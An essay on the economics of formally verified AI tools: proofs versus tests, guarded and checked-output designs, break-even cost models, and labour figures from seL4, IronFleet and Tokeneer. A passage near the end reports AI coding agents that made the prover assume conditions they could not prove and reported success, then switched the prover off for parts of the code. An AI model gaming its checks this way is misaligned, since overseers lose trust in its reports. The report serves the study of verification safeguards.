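# Can formally verified AI tools compete with unverified AI products?

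## What a verified AI tool is and what it competes with

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to establish that a system, usually a computer program or a chip, meets a written specification, with a machine checking the proof. Over several decades, researchers have used it to build an operating system kernel, a C compiler and a stack of cryptographic protocols. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it remains uncommon in industry, even among engineers who write software for aircraft and medical devices. The main reason is cost, since a single large proof has taken specialists years. AI increases the demand for proofs, because people want to give AI products jobs where mistakes are expensive, and it reduces the work of writing them, because it can now write much of a proof itself. But a developer who pays for a proof still has to win customers who can usually buy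 a similar product without one.

### How a proof differs from a test

Suppose a hospital program suggests a drug dose, and no patient should ever get more than 50 milligrams. The program multiplies the patient's weight by a rate to get a number x. If x > 50 it returns 50; otherwise it returns x. A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. Here it is one line:

> For every weight and every rate, the returned dose is at most 50.

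A tester would run the program on, say, ten thousand patients and look for a dose above 50. A proof covers every possible input by checking the program's only two branches. If x > 50, the program returns 50, which is at most 50. Otherwise, x is at most 50, and the program returns x. The specification holds in both cases.

However, computers approximate real numbers with a finite set of floating-point numbers, which includes a special value called "not a number" for the results of meaningless operations such as zero divided by zero. Checking whether this value is greater than 50 returns "false", and so does checking whether it is at most 50. If a faulty scale sends this value as the weight, the program takes the second branch and returns "not a number" as the dose. Tests on ten thousand ordinary patients would not have revealed this bug. An attempt to prove the program correct for floating-point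 arithmetic would have failed at that step, and the engineer would have found the bug. A proof that assumed idealised real numbers would have succeeded despite the bug and misled anyone who relied on it.

Testing yields a statistical estimate. If a program fails on a fraction p of uses, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. So ten thousand tests without a failure support a failure rate below roughly 3 in 10,000, provided that future patients resemble the ones in the test. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives an example of how this kind of assumption can fail. If human drivers learn to behave more aggressively around self-driving cars, a car's million safe miles are no longer much evidence that it will be safe in the future.

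Engineers write serious proofs in a proof assistant, which is software such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq that also checks each step. Finding a proof can be very hard because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length, but checking one is easy. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) cites a 300-line Python checker for the Metamath system that takes time proportional to the length of the proof. So an unreliable AI can safely write proofs. If it hallucinates a step, the checker rejects the step and the AI has to try again.

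A proof still depends on trusted assumptions, which are the things it takes for granted, such as the hardware, the checker itself and the model of the environment. It also depends on the specification being right. A program that gives everybody a dose of zero satisfies the line above, and so does one that gives 50 milligrams to a child for whom 30 would be fatal. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) describes how engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their guarantee covered bugs in the code but not a short circuit, a defective transistor or the physics of landing. One analysis that Dickson cites attributes only about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions to software.

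### Three designs

A verified AI tool is an AI product for a limited task, with a formal proof of at least one property that matters to safety or correctness. Its closest rival is unverified narrow AI, a product for the same task whose maker has tested it but proved nothing about it. Requiring only one proved property is a low standard, and what the buyer gets depends heavily on which part of the product the proof covers.

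In a **checked-output tool**, an unverified model proposes answers and a small trusted program accepts only those with a valid proof or certificate. Dalrymple and colleagues describe one that would translate C code into Rust. The model can write the translation in any way, but it must also supply a proof that the new program behaves like the old one and lacks certain classes of security hole. Every accepted answer meets the specification. However, the tool isn't guaranteed to find an acceptable answer, so the customer may wait a long time or, on a hard case, get nothing.

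A **guarded model** is an unverified model whose actions pass through a verified component that blocks or replaces unsafe ones. The dose program above becomes a guard if x comes from a neural network instead of the multiplication, and if the engineer has fixed the bug. The machine then never delivers a dose above 50, whatever the network outputs, but there is still no proof that 20 or 40 is the right dose for this patient.

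Guarding a physical system is harder because blocking an action can also be dangerous, as when a car's controller switches off on the motorway. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach by Nora Ammann, describes a standard solution called the "simplex" architecture. An advanced controller runs the system as long as a check confirms that a simpler, more conservative controller could still bring it back to safety. The check may need to look only a couple of time steps ahead, which is far easier than proving that the advanced controller will always be safe.

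The proof in a **verified network** concerns the neural network's own input-output behaviour. A typical property is that changing an image by less than a stated amount never alters the network's label for it. A network can be provably stable in this sense and still be wrong, for example if it labels a harmless mole as cancer. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs whose labels are both correct and proven stable.

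The problem with this design is scale. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds calls model weights intractable to reason about, because even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Hatfield-Dodds adds that proofs which treat floating-point numbers as real numbers give irrelevant conclusions, the same problem as the dose bug on a much larger scale. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), also concedes that a direct proof about a neural network controlling a power grid may be infeasible. Ammann instead proposes training a certificate alongside the controller. The classic kind is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls at every step, so the system must settle down. AI does the harder task of finding the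 function, and a small checker confirms that it falls.

A guard's proof also remains valid when the developer swaps in a better model, because it doesn't depend on the model, whereas a proof about a network's weights no longer applies once someone retrains the network.

### The break-even condition

Kleppmann has a short explanation of why most software goes unverified: the expected cost of the bugs is lower than the expected cost of the proofs that would remove them. Part of the reason, Kleppmann suggests, is that users bear the cost of the bugs while developers would have to pay for the proofs. For someone choosing between a verified tool and its unverified rival, this becomes an inequality. The buyer gains from the verified tool when

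> A + M ≥ ΔP + Q + D

where A is the expected loss avoided that the buyer itself would have borne, M is the value of entry to markets that require proof, ΔP is the price difference, Q is the value of lost performance and D is the cost of delay, for instance from getting new features later.

Two of these terms need opening up. A seller that passes on its costs, with no extra margin, charges a price difference of

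> ΔP = F/n + c

where F is the fixed cost of specification and proof, n is the number of units sold and c is the extra cost per unit of running and maintaining the verified parts. The loss avoided is a product:

> A = b × k × E

Here E is the expected loss from the unverified tool's errors, k is the share of that loss that the proved property would prevent, and b is the share that falls on the buyer. If proofs could rule out every software failure in a Mars lander, k would be about 0.2, based on Dickson's figure.

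In an invented example, the specification and proof for the dosing tool cost £2 million, and errors by the unverified rival cost £50,000 per licence over the licence's life. The cap on doses would prevent a fifth of that loss, or £10,000. The hospital bears half of the loss, and patients and insurers bear the rest, so A is £5,000. Maintenance adds £500 per licence, and lost performance and delay together cost the hospital another £500. No market requires proof, so M is zero.

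| Licences sold | Proof cost per licence | Price difference | Total cost to the hospital | Loss avoided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | £20,000 | £20,500 | £21,000 | £5,000 |
| 500 | £4,000 | £4,500 | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| 5,000 | £400 | £900 | £1,400 | £5,000 |

The tool breaks even at 500 licences. It would break even at 223 if the hospital bore the whole loss, or at 50 if AI cut the fixed cost tenfold. The price and the number of licences sold also depend on each other. A seller who expects 5,000 sales can set a price that every hospital in the example would gladly pay, but one who expects only 100 has to quote a price that nobody will pay.

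The value of E depends on how good the unverified rival is, and an unverified product can still be carefully tested. Hypothesis, a library that Hatfield-Dodds maintained, automatically searches for inputs that violate a property the programmer has written down. About a million developers use it. Such a search might well have found the "not a number" bug for very little money. A verified tool is therefore worth its price only if it prevents enough of the errors that this kind of testing misses.

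### The dispute over cost and competition

Much of the argument about whether verified AI can compete comes from a debate about a more ambitious family of methods called "guaranteed safe AI". Dalrymple and colleagues, who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed it. Such a system needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings; a safety specification; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it doesn't. They claim that such systems could remain competitive with AI that has no guarantees.

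The paper acknowledges that this isn't true yet and that strong guarantees impose a "very high burden" of specialised labour even for fairly simple properties of software. It predicts that AI will take over much of that labour and that reuse will spread the rest. Developers have to pay for a thorough set of safety tests again for each new AI system, which tempts them to cut corners. A specification and a proof method, once they exist, could serve the next system at a much lower marginal cost. In the terms above, F would be spread over the sales of several products instead of one. This argument seems right for guards and output checkers, but reuse helps much less with a verified network, which needs a new proof after each retraining.

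Tegmark and Omohundro go further, expecting AI to prove properties of programs routinely, far faster than people can, and without reducing performance. They argue that neural networks are special because of how well they learn. Once a network has found a good algorithm, other AI could extract it and rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof, and the code should run just as well. If so, Q is about zero. Their evidence is thin. They point out that older methods beat neural networks at basic tasks such as low-dimensional interpolation, but such tasks are much simpler than reading an X-ray. In a 2026 thesis, Ammann allows for neural controllers and looks for certificates about them, which suggests that even people sympathetic to the idea are not relying on the rewrite.

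Dickson accepts that AI will help prove theorems but says the difficulty lies in the earlier work of modelling and specification. Collecting accurate data about the starting state of a real system can be the hardest and most expensive part, and AI had shown few signs of making it cheap. Dickson also argues that proofs that a drone cannot cause harm would be worth so much money that somebody would be selling them if they were remotely practical. A buyer of a physical machine also needs to know that it matches the one in the proof, which Dickson thinks would take intensive and continuing inspection. That inspection would add to c on every unit, however cheap the proofs become.

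The market argument is decent evidence about past costs. How well it holds up now depends on how much of the fixed cost, F, comes from writing proofs. If proofs make up 80% of F and AI eliminates that part, F falls fivefold but no further. Both sides seem to agree about what remains. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and surrounding assumptions, which people will still have to audit carefully, and Kleppmann expects the challenge to move there too. They disagree about how much work that leaves. Kleppmann says writing a specification is vastly quicker than writing a proof by hand, but he has software in mind, while Dickson has human bodies and viruses in mind, so they could both be right.

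Ammann replies to Dickson that a world model only has to be sound, not exact, which means it must allow everything that can really happen. A model can support a guarantee by bounding a temperature below 50 degrees, without predicting the temperature. This makes modelling easier, but it probably shifts some of the burden to Q. The more possibilities a model allows, the more often a guard will block an action that would have been fine.

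Narrow tasks also avoid the hardest of Dickson's examples, such as proving that a DNA sequence is harmless to humans, which would require biological knowledge that nobody has. Proving that a synthesiser refuses to make certain listed pathogens, one of the nearer-term targets that Dalrymple and colleagues mention, is much easier. But such targets have a smaller market, and a critic commenting under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked for an estimate of how much economically valuable work can be formally verified at all.

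Even if proofs were free, verified tools could still lose to unverified products if they can do less. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that an AI which only gives people information to act on will lose to one that acts for itself. Part of the argument rests on Amdahl's law, which says that the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the time the other parts take. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading algorithm's decisions, improving the algorithm can at most double the speed of those decisions. Gwern also points out that an agent can always decline to act, so given enough data it should do at least as well as an AI that only gives information. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, says that labs build agents because their users want them.

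Hatfield-Dodds applies similar reasoning directly to verification, and calls the plan of building verified software instead of generally capable AI "uncompetitive". Explicit software won't outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. Customers can also easily undo a tool's restrictions by asking it for the best next action, carrying that action out, and repeating this in a loop.

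These are good arguments against verified tools as a replacement for general AI, but they bear less on the choice between two products for one narrow task. Gwern's "tool" waits for a human, while a guarded model can act on its own after a fast automatic check. A guarded model can also contain the same network as its unverified rival. The performance gap is then only the time the guard takes and the good actions it wrongly blocks. Gwern's point about agents still applies, because an unguarded model can choose any action a guard would permit, and others too. But it depends on Gwern's condition that the model has enough data to learn when not to act, and data on rare disasters is scarce. Checked-output tools are more exposed to Gwern's arguments than guarded models, because a slow search for a proof can delay an answer just as a slow human can. Gwern allows that regulation and fear of extreme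 losses may slow the adoption of freer systems, though "the pressure will always be there". Gwern also links to a book-length argument by Eric Drexler, from 2019, that narrow tools will win economically.

Proponents have changed their minds about the remaining term, M, the value of markets that require proof. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted something like drug approval, in which powerful hardware would run only code that comes with a proof of compliance. Such a rule would eliminate unverified competitors. ARIA's programme originally aimed to build consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". Ammann's thesis now describes timely international agreement on this as less likely. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), Dalrymple, who used to direct the programme, has moved away from the formal-verification agenda and no longer finds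 global coordination on safe AI use plausible, but still regards verified artifacts as essential.

The programme has since turned to products that might succeed without a universal rule, starting with cybersecurity. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose operators now use the open internet for connections that once ran on dedicated wires. Dalrymple also expected general frontier models to supply most of the necessary AI capabilities by default, and ARIA put £18 million that it had set aside for training specialised models into its verification tools instead.

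## Estimating the labour of specification and proof

Almost everything in the dosing example depended on F, the fixed cost of the specification and proof. F is mostly the cost of people's time. The best records of that time come from projects that finished before AI could write useful proofs, so they provide a baseline for estimating how much labour AI could save.

### Five steps and the people who do them

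The work begins with writing the specification. In *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), Gernot Heiser, who helped develop the verified operating system kernel seL4, gives the example of a program that sorts a list of numbers. A natural specification requires the output to be as long as the input and in increasing order. But a program that ignores the numbers it is given and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on, up to the right length, satisfies this. Requiring every number in the output to occur in the input doesn't fix the problem, because a program may still turn [1, 0, 1] into [0, 0, 1]. The specification also has to require that each number occurs equally often in both lists. Each added condition makes the proof longer, even though the sorting code stays the same.

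Specification requires knowledge of the job the software will do and the ability to write formal logic, and one person rarely has both. *Engineering the Tokeneer Enclave Protection Software* (Barnes, Chapman and colleagues, 2006) describes how the US National Security Agency (NSA) reviewed a specification written in Z, a notation that uses set theory. In principle one person with both kinds of knowledge could have done the review, but the agency used a few people who knew the problem and one who was fluent in Z. With good teaching, customers can learn to read Z in a few days, but learning to write it to a professional standard takes longer.

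The team then has to model the environment by stating mathematically how the hardware, network or physical surroundings behave. IronFleet was a Microsoft Research project that built two verified distributed systems. Its developers wanted to prove that a client who keeps resending a request eventually gets a reply. Nobody can prove this for a network that never delivers anything, so they assumed that messages eventually arrive within some maximum delay, that clocks are wrong by at most a fixed amount, and that enough of the machines keep running without exhausting their memory. Only engineers who know the real machines can judge whether such assumptions are safe.

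The third step is to design the system so that somebody can prove it correct. The seL4 developers wrote a prototype in Haskell, which translates easily into logic, before writing any C. They also made the kernel handle one event at a time, mostly with interrupts switched off, so that the proof didn't have to cover every order in which two operations might overlap. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) reports that the verifiers' freedom to rearrange code, after talking to the designers about the effect on speed, was an important factor in their productivity. A company that brings in proof engineers after it has finished the design loses that freedom.

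Most of the proof effort goes into invariants, which are facts that hold before and after every operation. One invariant in seL4 is that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the right type. The proof engineer must find the invariants and show that no operation breaks any of them. A new operation can break an invariant that much of the existing proof relies on. In the larger of seL4's two main proofs, invariants took 80% of the effort.

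Finally, somebody has to review the assumptions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* argues that a complete list of them reduces what people must trust from many thousands of lines of code to a few small, specific pieces. But people still have to check those pieces against the real world. seL4's proof of confidentiality, for example, effectively assumes that devices can't write directly to memory. It also leaves out time, so it can't rule out an attacker learning a secret by measuring how long an operation takes. A hardware or security specialist is better placed to notice such gaps than an expert in logic.

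Reliable counts of the people who can do the proving are hard to find, but indirect evidence suggests that there aren't many. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) puts the Archive of Formal Proofs, a shared library of work in the proof assistant Isabelle, at 1.4 million lines, with an average entry of about 4,700. The seL4 proofs alone came to more than 600,000 lines. Barnes and colleagues warn that the learning curve is steep for many organisations, which need training and a continuing mentor. They leave open whether anyone but "the professionals at Praxis", the company that did the work, could follow its process. IronFleet's developers also reported a distinct learning curve. A firm that can afford eleven person-years of proof therefore can't assume that it could hire eleven people and finish in a year.

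### What seL4 cost

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, and a microkernel such as seL4 keeps that part as small as possible. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 of the C lines, but not the assembly code or the code that starts the machine.

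The group's main result, finished in July 2009, is a proof that the C code does only what an abstract specification allows. The group first showed that a detailed, executable specification, derived from the Haskell prototype, is faithful to the abstract one, and then that the C code is faithful to the executable one. Heiser points out that the often-quoted figure of 200,000 lines of proof includes proofs that software generated, and that people wrote 165,000 lines, or about 19 for each line of code.

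Klein and colleagues' 2014 paper divides the effort as follows.

| Work | Person-years |
| --- | --- |
| Design, Haskell prototype and C code | 2.2 |
| Reusable tools and proof libraries | 9 |
| Abstract and executable specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof linking the two specifications | 8 |
| Proof linking the C code to the executable specification | 3 |
| Total | 22.7 |

The nine person-years spent on tools included work on libraries for reasoning about fixed-size machine words, which another project could reuse. The group estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take six person-years, or eight including development of the kernel.

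The whole project cost $362 per line of code, and the repeat would cost $127. Both figures imply about $140,000 per person-year. The group compares them with the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products, which has seven levels of assurance. The industry's rule of thumb for the sixth level was $1,000 per line. The group gave this figure as $10,000 in its 2009 paper and later called that an "embarrassing typo". seL4 has a formal link between its design and its code, which even the seventh level doesn't require. So the kernel came with stronger evidence than conventional certification provides, at about a third of the price. The comparison is rough, because the $1,000 is a rule of thumb and seL4 was a university project that didn't have to buy a certificate.

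A seller competing with an unverified product needs to compare verified development with ordinary development, because the rival doesn't pay for high-assurance certification either. An ordinary kernel of seL4's size would take four person-years, according to a standard estimating program. Pistachio, an earlier unverified microkernel, took about six. Including the tools, seL4 took 5.7 times the program's estimate, which Klein and colleagues' 2017 paper gives as a factor of about five. Without the tools, it took 13.7 person-years, or 2.3 times as long as Pistachio, in line with the factor of two to three that *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) reports. The hypothetical repeat would take twice the program's estimate. The factor of five probably applies to a firm verifying a new kind of product, for which nobody has built the libraries yet.

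Once the main proof existed, proving further properties took much less work, because the team could prove them about the abstract specification and transfer them to the code. Integrity, meaning that no program can change data without permission, took only 7.4 person-months, while confidentiality took 40.7. Almost half of the confidentiality work, 18.5 person-months, went on making the specification deterministic and repairing the proofs that relied on it. The original specification had left open some choices through which an implementation could have leaked secrets. The team estimated that proving confidentiality directly about the C code would have taken at least another 20 person-years.

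Students' projects and a port to another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before its verification started in earnest. Verification uncovered 144 more, many of them simple typing errors that could still crash the kernel or open a security hole. The earlier stage of the proof had led to some 500 changes in the two specifications, about half of them because of bugs. The abstract specification took only four months to write, but its first version contained errors that the team discovered through years of work on the proof.

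seL4 gave up little speed in its most important operation, sending a message from one program to another. On the same board, a message took 227 processor cycles in the verified kernel, 206 in OKL4, a related kernel with hand-written assembly code, and 188 in the team's best unverified version of seL4. The verified kernel was therefore about 21% slower than it could have been. The team saw no fundamental obstacle to proving the faster version, but a small optimisation that took a day to write took two or three days to verify, and the gains kept getting smaller.

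The kernel did much worse on its guaranteed response time to an interrupt, such as a signal from a sensor. The team could guarantee a response within 481 microseconds, although the longest delay it observed was 95 microseconds. It thought it could have reduced the guarantee to about 60 without verification, compared with 41 for QNX, a commercial real-time system. That would have meant allowing interrupts at more points, each requiring new invariants that are hard to prove. Half a millisecond is fast enough for many machines but not all, so a buyer who wants a guard for a fast robot should check this figure before the message speed.

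### Two cheaper projects

IronFleet produced one system that keeps copies of a service consistent across several machines and another that spreads a database over them. The developers wrote 5,114 lines of code and 39,253 lines of proof, or 7.7 lines of proof per line of code. They also give a ratio of 3.6 to 1, which excludes the proofs about the communication protocols. The project took about 3.7 person-years, including the time spent inventing the method.

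The copying system's peak throughput was up to 2.4 times lower than that of an unverified rival, while the database performed competitively with Redis, a popular unverified database. Both systems lacked standard features of their rivals, such as recovery after a crash. The developers attributed part of the speed gap to the effort of proving each optimisation, so a team with a fixed budget can make fewer of them.

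Tokeneer controls the door to a secure room by checking a visitor's smartcard and fingerprint. The NSA commissioned Praxis, a British company, to rebuild part of it to test whether rigorous methods could be cost-effective. Barnes and colleagues report that the core took 260 person-days for 9,939 lines, or 38 lines per person-day, although that time also covers some supporting software. Independent testers simulated a year of use and found two failures within the project's scope, both omissions from the user manual. By 2006 nobody had reported a defect in the core code.

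With a working year of 220 days, the three projects compare like this:

| Project | Lines of code | Effort | Lines per person-day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| seL4, with reusable tools | 8,700 | 22.7 person-years | 1.7 |
| seL4, without them | 8,700 | 13.7 person-years | 2.9 |
| IronFleet | 5,114 | 3.7 person-years | 6.3 |
| Tokeneer core | 9,939 | 260 person-days | 38 |

Tokeneer's productivity figure is somewhat too high because independent testers did most of the system testing. Praxis spent only 4% of its effort on this testing, which usually takes 25% of the effort on its projects. Adjusting for this gives about 30 lines a day. Praxis High Integrity Systems (2006) reported 28 lines a day and 0.04 defects per thousand lines on another security product, so 30 looks normal for the company.

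That is still ten times seL4's rate, mainly because Praxis proved less. Praxis checked each property by whatever method seemed most suitable, which could be a proof, an automatic analysis, a test or a careful review by a colleague. Barnes and colleagues call this approach "semi-formal". Praxis also wrote in SPARK, a restricted version of Ada that excludes many common mistakes, and used an established process on a fairly simple product. The seL4 team had to deal with C, in which a program can alter almost any part of memory, and proved the kernel's complete behaviour while still inventing the tools.

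IronFleet's proofs also covered complete behaviour. They took less work than seL4's, partly because the developers used Dafny, a language whose verifier passes each proof obligation to an automatic solver. The solver completed many steps that an Isabelle user would have written by hand. The solver works well if the problem isn't too complicated, but the developers had to hide irrelevant definitions from it to stop it searching for too long. Heiser doubts that automatic methods will soon handle anything as complex as seL4. Distributed systems can also have very short specifications. IronFleet's top-level specifications took 85 and 34 lines, because a correct set of copies should behave like one machine. seL4's abstract specification took 4,900 lines.

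AdaCore's *Tokeneer Fully Verified with SPARK 2014* (2018) describes moving the code to a newer version of SPARK, which AdaCore maintains. Praxis's result held up fairly well. At first the new tools couldn't prove 234 of their checks. After some changes, mostly to the conditions that programmers write into the code for the prover, 39 remained. Most of these concerned the length of text strings, and engineers justified all 39 by hand.

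### How cost grows with the specification

Heiser mainly criticises researchers for comparing projects by lines of proof per line of code. This ratio is misleading because, as the sorting example shows, a stricter specification changes the proof without changing the code. An estimate should therefore start from the specification.

Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, measured 15,018 proved statements from seL4 and two other large software proofs, with about 215,000 lines of proof between them. They found that the length of a proof grows roughly with the square of the size of the statement. The size of a statement here is the number of distinct definitions on which it depends, directly or through other definitions. Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014), in *Productivity for proof engineering*, had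 already found that effort grows in proportion to the length of the proof. If S is the size of the statement, P the length of its proof and L the labour, then

> P ≈ aS² and L ≈ eP, so L ≈ eaS²

where a and e are constants that depend on the project. Doubling S multiplies the labour of proof by four, and even a 10% increase in S adds 21%.

The square plausibly arises because an engineer proving an invariant has to consider every piece of state it mentions and every operation that might change that state. If the numbers of both double, the engineer has four times as many combinations to check.

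The rest of the work grows more slowly. Klein and colleagues' 2017 paper reports that the length of seL4's code was proportional to the length of its specification. If the labour of writing each is also proportional to its length, a team with the libraries already in place could use the figures above to work out how much labour doubling a specification like seL4's would take.

| Person-years | Original | Doubled, all parts connected | Doubled, two independent halves |
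| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design and code | 2.2 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Specification | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Proof | 11 | 44 | 22 |
| Total | 13.7 | 49.4 | 27.4 |
| Cost at $140,000 a year | $1.9 million | $6.9 million | $3.8 million |

The last column uses Heiser's argument that if a specification of size S splits into k equal and independent parts, the labour of proof is proportional to k(S/k)², or S²/k. In practice the saving is smaller because somebody also has to prove that the parts work together. Some systems can hardly be split at all. Heiser thinks seL4 is one of them because almost everything in it is connected to everything else.

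These numbers are only good enough for a first budget. The constant a varied widely between projects, and the fit was much weaker before the researchers removed unnecessary detail from the statements. A later study of the whole Archive of Formal Proofs found a good fit in only about 50 of some 200 entries, although software proofs were well represented among those 50. All this evidence comes from Isabelle, so the quadratic relationship may not hold for automatic provers like IronFleet's. The researchers also measured individual statements, which need not grow at the same rate as a product's whole specification.

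Klein and colleagues also tried to predict the size of seL4's code from function points, a standard measure of software based on its users' requirements. The correlation was poor, whereas the formal specification predicted code size well. So a developer probably can't estimate the cost of a proof from a product description and needs to draft the formal specification first. seL4's abstract specification took four months, less than 2% of the project, so a funder could reasonably pay for a similar draft before deciding whether to pay for the rest.

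### Where the remaining bugs are

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients, and some invalidated the correctness guarantee.

The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools, and the "shim", the thin layer of unverified code that connects verified code to the operating system and the network. *Study of correctness of verified systems*, MIT CSAIL's lecture notes on the paper, explains that a specification can guarantee too little or too much, for example about whether the system may carry out the same request twice.

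In a mailing-list thread about the paper, Faria (2017) pointed out a more encouraging result. The researchers had spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the protocols, which the proofs covered, and had found none, whereas protocol bugs have been found in unverified distributed systems. Jones (2017) replied that this was the wrong comparison, and that the useful question is which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. His objection is fair, and buyers need an answer to that question. Pistachio is the closest unverified equivalent to seL4, but the seL4 team compared only the two kernels' costs, not their reliability.

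The study suggests how to divide a budget. The two specifications took about 4% of the work specific to seL4. IronFleet has 1,400 lines of specification and more than 39,000 lines of proof. If the remaining bugs are in the specifications and at the edges of the proof, then once the main proof exists, another month of testing those parts will probably find more bugs than another month of proving. An engineer can use ordinary tests, such as trying examples against the specification or sending random malformed messages to the shim. Praxis divided its effort quite differently from the other two teams. On Tokeneer, it spent 96 person-days on requirements, specification and design, and 75 on code and proof. This may partly explain why the testers found so little, though a door controller is also easier to get right than a distributed system.

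### Specifications for AI tasks

The specifications discussed so far describe things that people invented. The designers of seL4 decided what each request to the kernel should do, so they could write down the correct response in every case. A doctor who looks for cancer in photographs of moles can't write down the correct answer for every possible photograph. Developers use machine learning for tasks where nobody knows how to write the rule. If somebody could define "malignant" precisely in terms of the pixels, a programmer could turn the definition into ordinary code and wouldn't need to train a network.

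The developer therefore has to specify something weaker. One option is stability, as in a verified network, but a stable label can still be wrong. Another is that the tool agrees with a panel of specialists in 95% of cases. That is closer to what a hospital wants, but it's a claim about a population of patients, so the team also has to describe mathematically which patients the tool will be used on and with which cameras. The specialists may also disagree with each other. Specialists with the time to settle hundreds of borderline cases are scarce, and a better theorem prover doesn't reduce the need for them.

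Mistakes in such a specification are also harder to find. The seL4 team found hundreds of problems because it had several descriptions of the same kernel and had to prove that they agreed. Proving general properties of the abstract specification, such as integrity, was a further check that it made sense. The mole has no second precise description to compare with the first, so the first can be checked only against more photographs and opinions.

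Some AI tasks have good specifications. For the C-to-Rust translator, the C program already defines what the Rust program should do. A short list of rules is enough to determine whether a model's proposed timetable works. A guard can also have a short specification, because the specification only has to define which actions are forbidden.

The difficulty returns when the developer wants the guard to prevent more harm. A cap of 50 milligrams takes one line to specify. A cap that depends on the patient's age, kidney function and other medicines needs a definition of each, a table that pharmacists agree on, and an assumption that the hospital's records are correct. Suppose this doubles the size of the dosing tool's specification and also doubles the share of the loss that the guard prevents, from a fifth to two fifths. If the whole £2 million was spent on proof labour, that cost rises to £8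 million under the square rule. Each hospital's avoided loss rises from £5,000 to £10,000. With the other costs unchanged, the tool breaks even at 889 licences, up from 500.

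## How far AI-written proofs lower the cost

Those break-even figures are for proofs written by people. In 2026 AI agents wrote nearly all of the proof in several large projects, and the better-documented software cases suggest that the agents cut human labour by a factor of roughly 17 to 40. They have helped much less with deciding what to prove. The agents also make the unverified rival cheaper to build, so cheaper proofs don't necessarily make a verified tool competitive.

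### The drafting loop

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, use "vericoding" to mean that a model receives a formal specification and writes both the program and its proof. Their procedure is simple:

1. A script gives the model the specification, with blanks for the code and the proof.
2. The model fills in the blanks.
3. The script searches the answer for known ways of cheating.
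4. The proof checker runs on the completed file.
5. If the answer passes both tests, the script accepts it. Otherwise it sends the error messages back to the model, which tries again, usually up to five times in all.

Suppose the model's first draft of the dosing program contains the "not a number" bug. The checker reports that it can't prove that the cap holds in the second branch. The model adds a line that returns zero when the weight isn't a number, and the second draft passes.

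AI agents prove many more theorems when they can choose their own approach and make more attempts. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) let Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, choose its own approach to proving whole theorems, with up to 30 attempts at each. It proved all 4,257 theorems in the core of Iris, a library for reasoning about programs whose simultaneous tasks share memory. Earlier systems, which made a model follow a fixed strategy, had proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems in their own tests, most of them easier. However, the Iris proofs have been public for years, so the model may have seen some of them in training. People had also already done a large part of the work by breaking the theory into statements that build on each other.

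### What the checker can't catch

The checker doesn't protect against hallucinated steps if the model can change what gets checked. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026), an engineer at the German security company secunet, describes having agents write and verify cryptographic software in SPARK. One agent couldn't prove some of its conditions, so it inserted commands telling the prover to assume them and then reported success. After Philipp banned this, agents switched the prover off for parts of the code. Philipp couldn't ban that outright, because some code, such as that for network connections, has to stay outside the proof.

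de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, writes that a proof "cannot be gamed". That is right about a finished proof of a fixed statement, but Philipp's agents gamed the arrangements around the proof. A developer can prevent most of this by locking the specification and listing the assumptions that a proof may use. Kan and colleagues did something similar with automatic rules that block unfinished proofs and altered theorems.

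Checkers can have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean, since patched, that made an invalid proof look checked. A cautious buyer can run the proof through a second, independently written checker. Lean (2026) lists three alternatives to its own reference checker.

No checker can determine whether a specification is the right one. In the extreme case, the specification is empty. For example, an engineer might mistype a condition and ask for a safe dose "for every weight both above 80 kg and below 8 kg". No such weight exists, so every program would satisfy the specification and the model would return a valid proof at once.

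Bursuc and colleagues used models to translate many of their specifications between proof languages, then inspected a random sample of the successful solutions. About 9% of the specifications in the sample were too weak, and another 15% were poorly translated. So in roughly a quarter of the sample, the model had proved something other than what the researchers intended. Weak specifications are easier to satisfy, so they are probably overrepresented among the successes. A company that lets AI draft specifications and keeps the ones it can prove will have the same problem.

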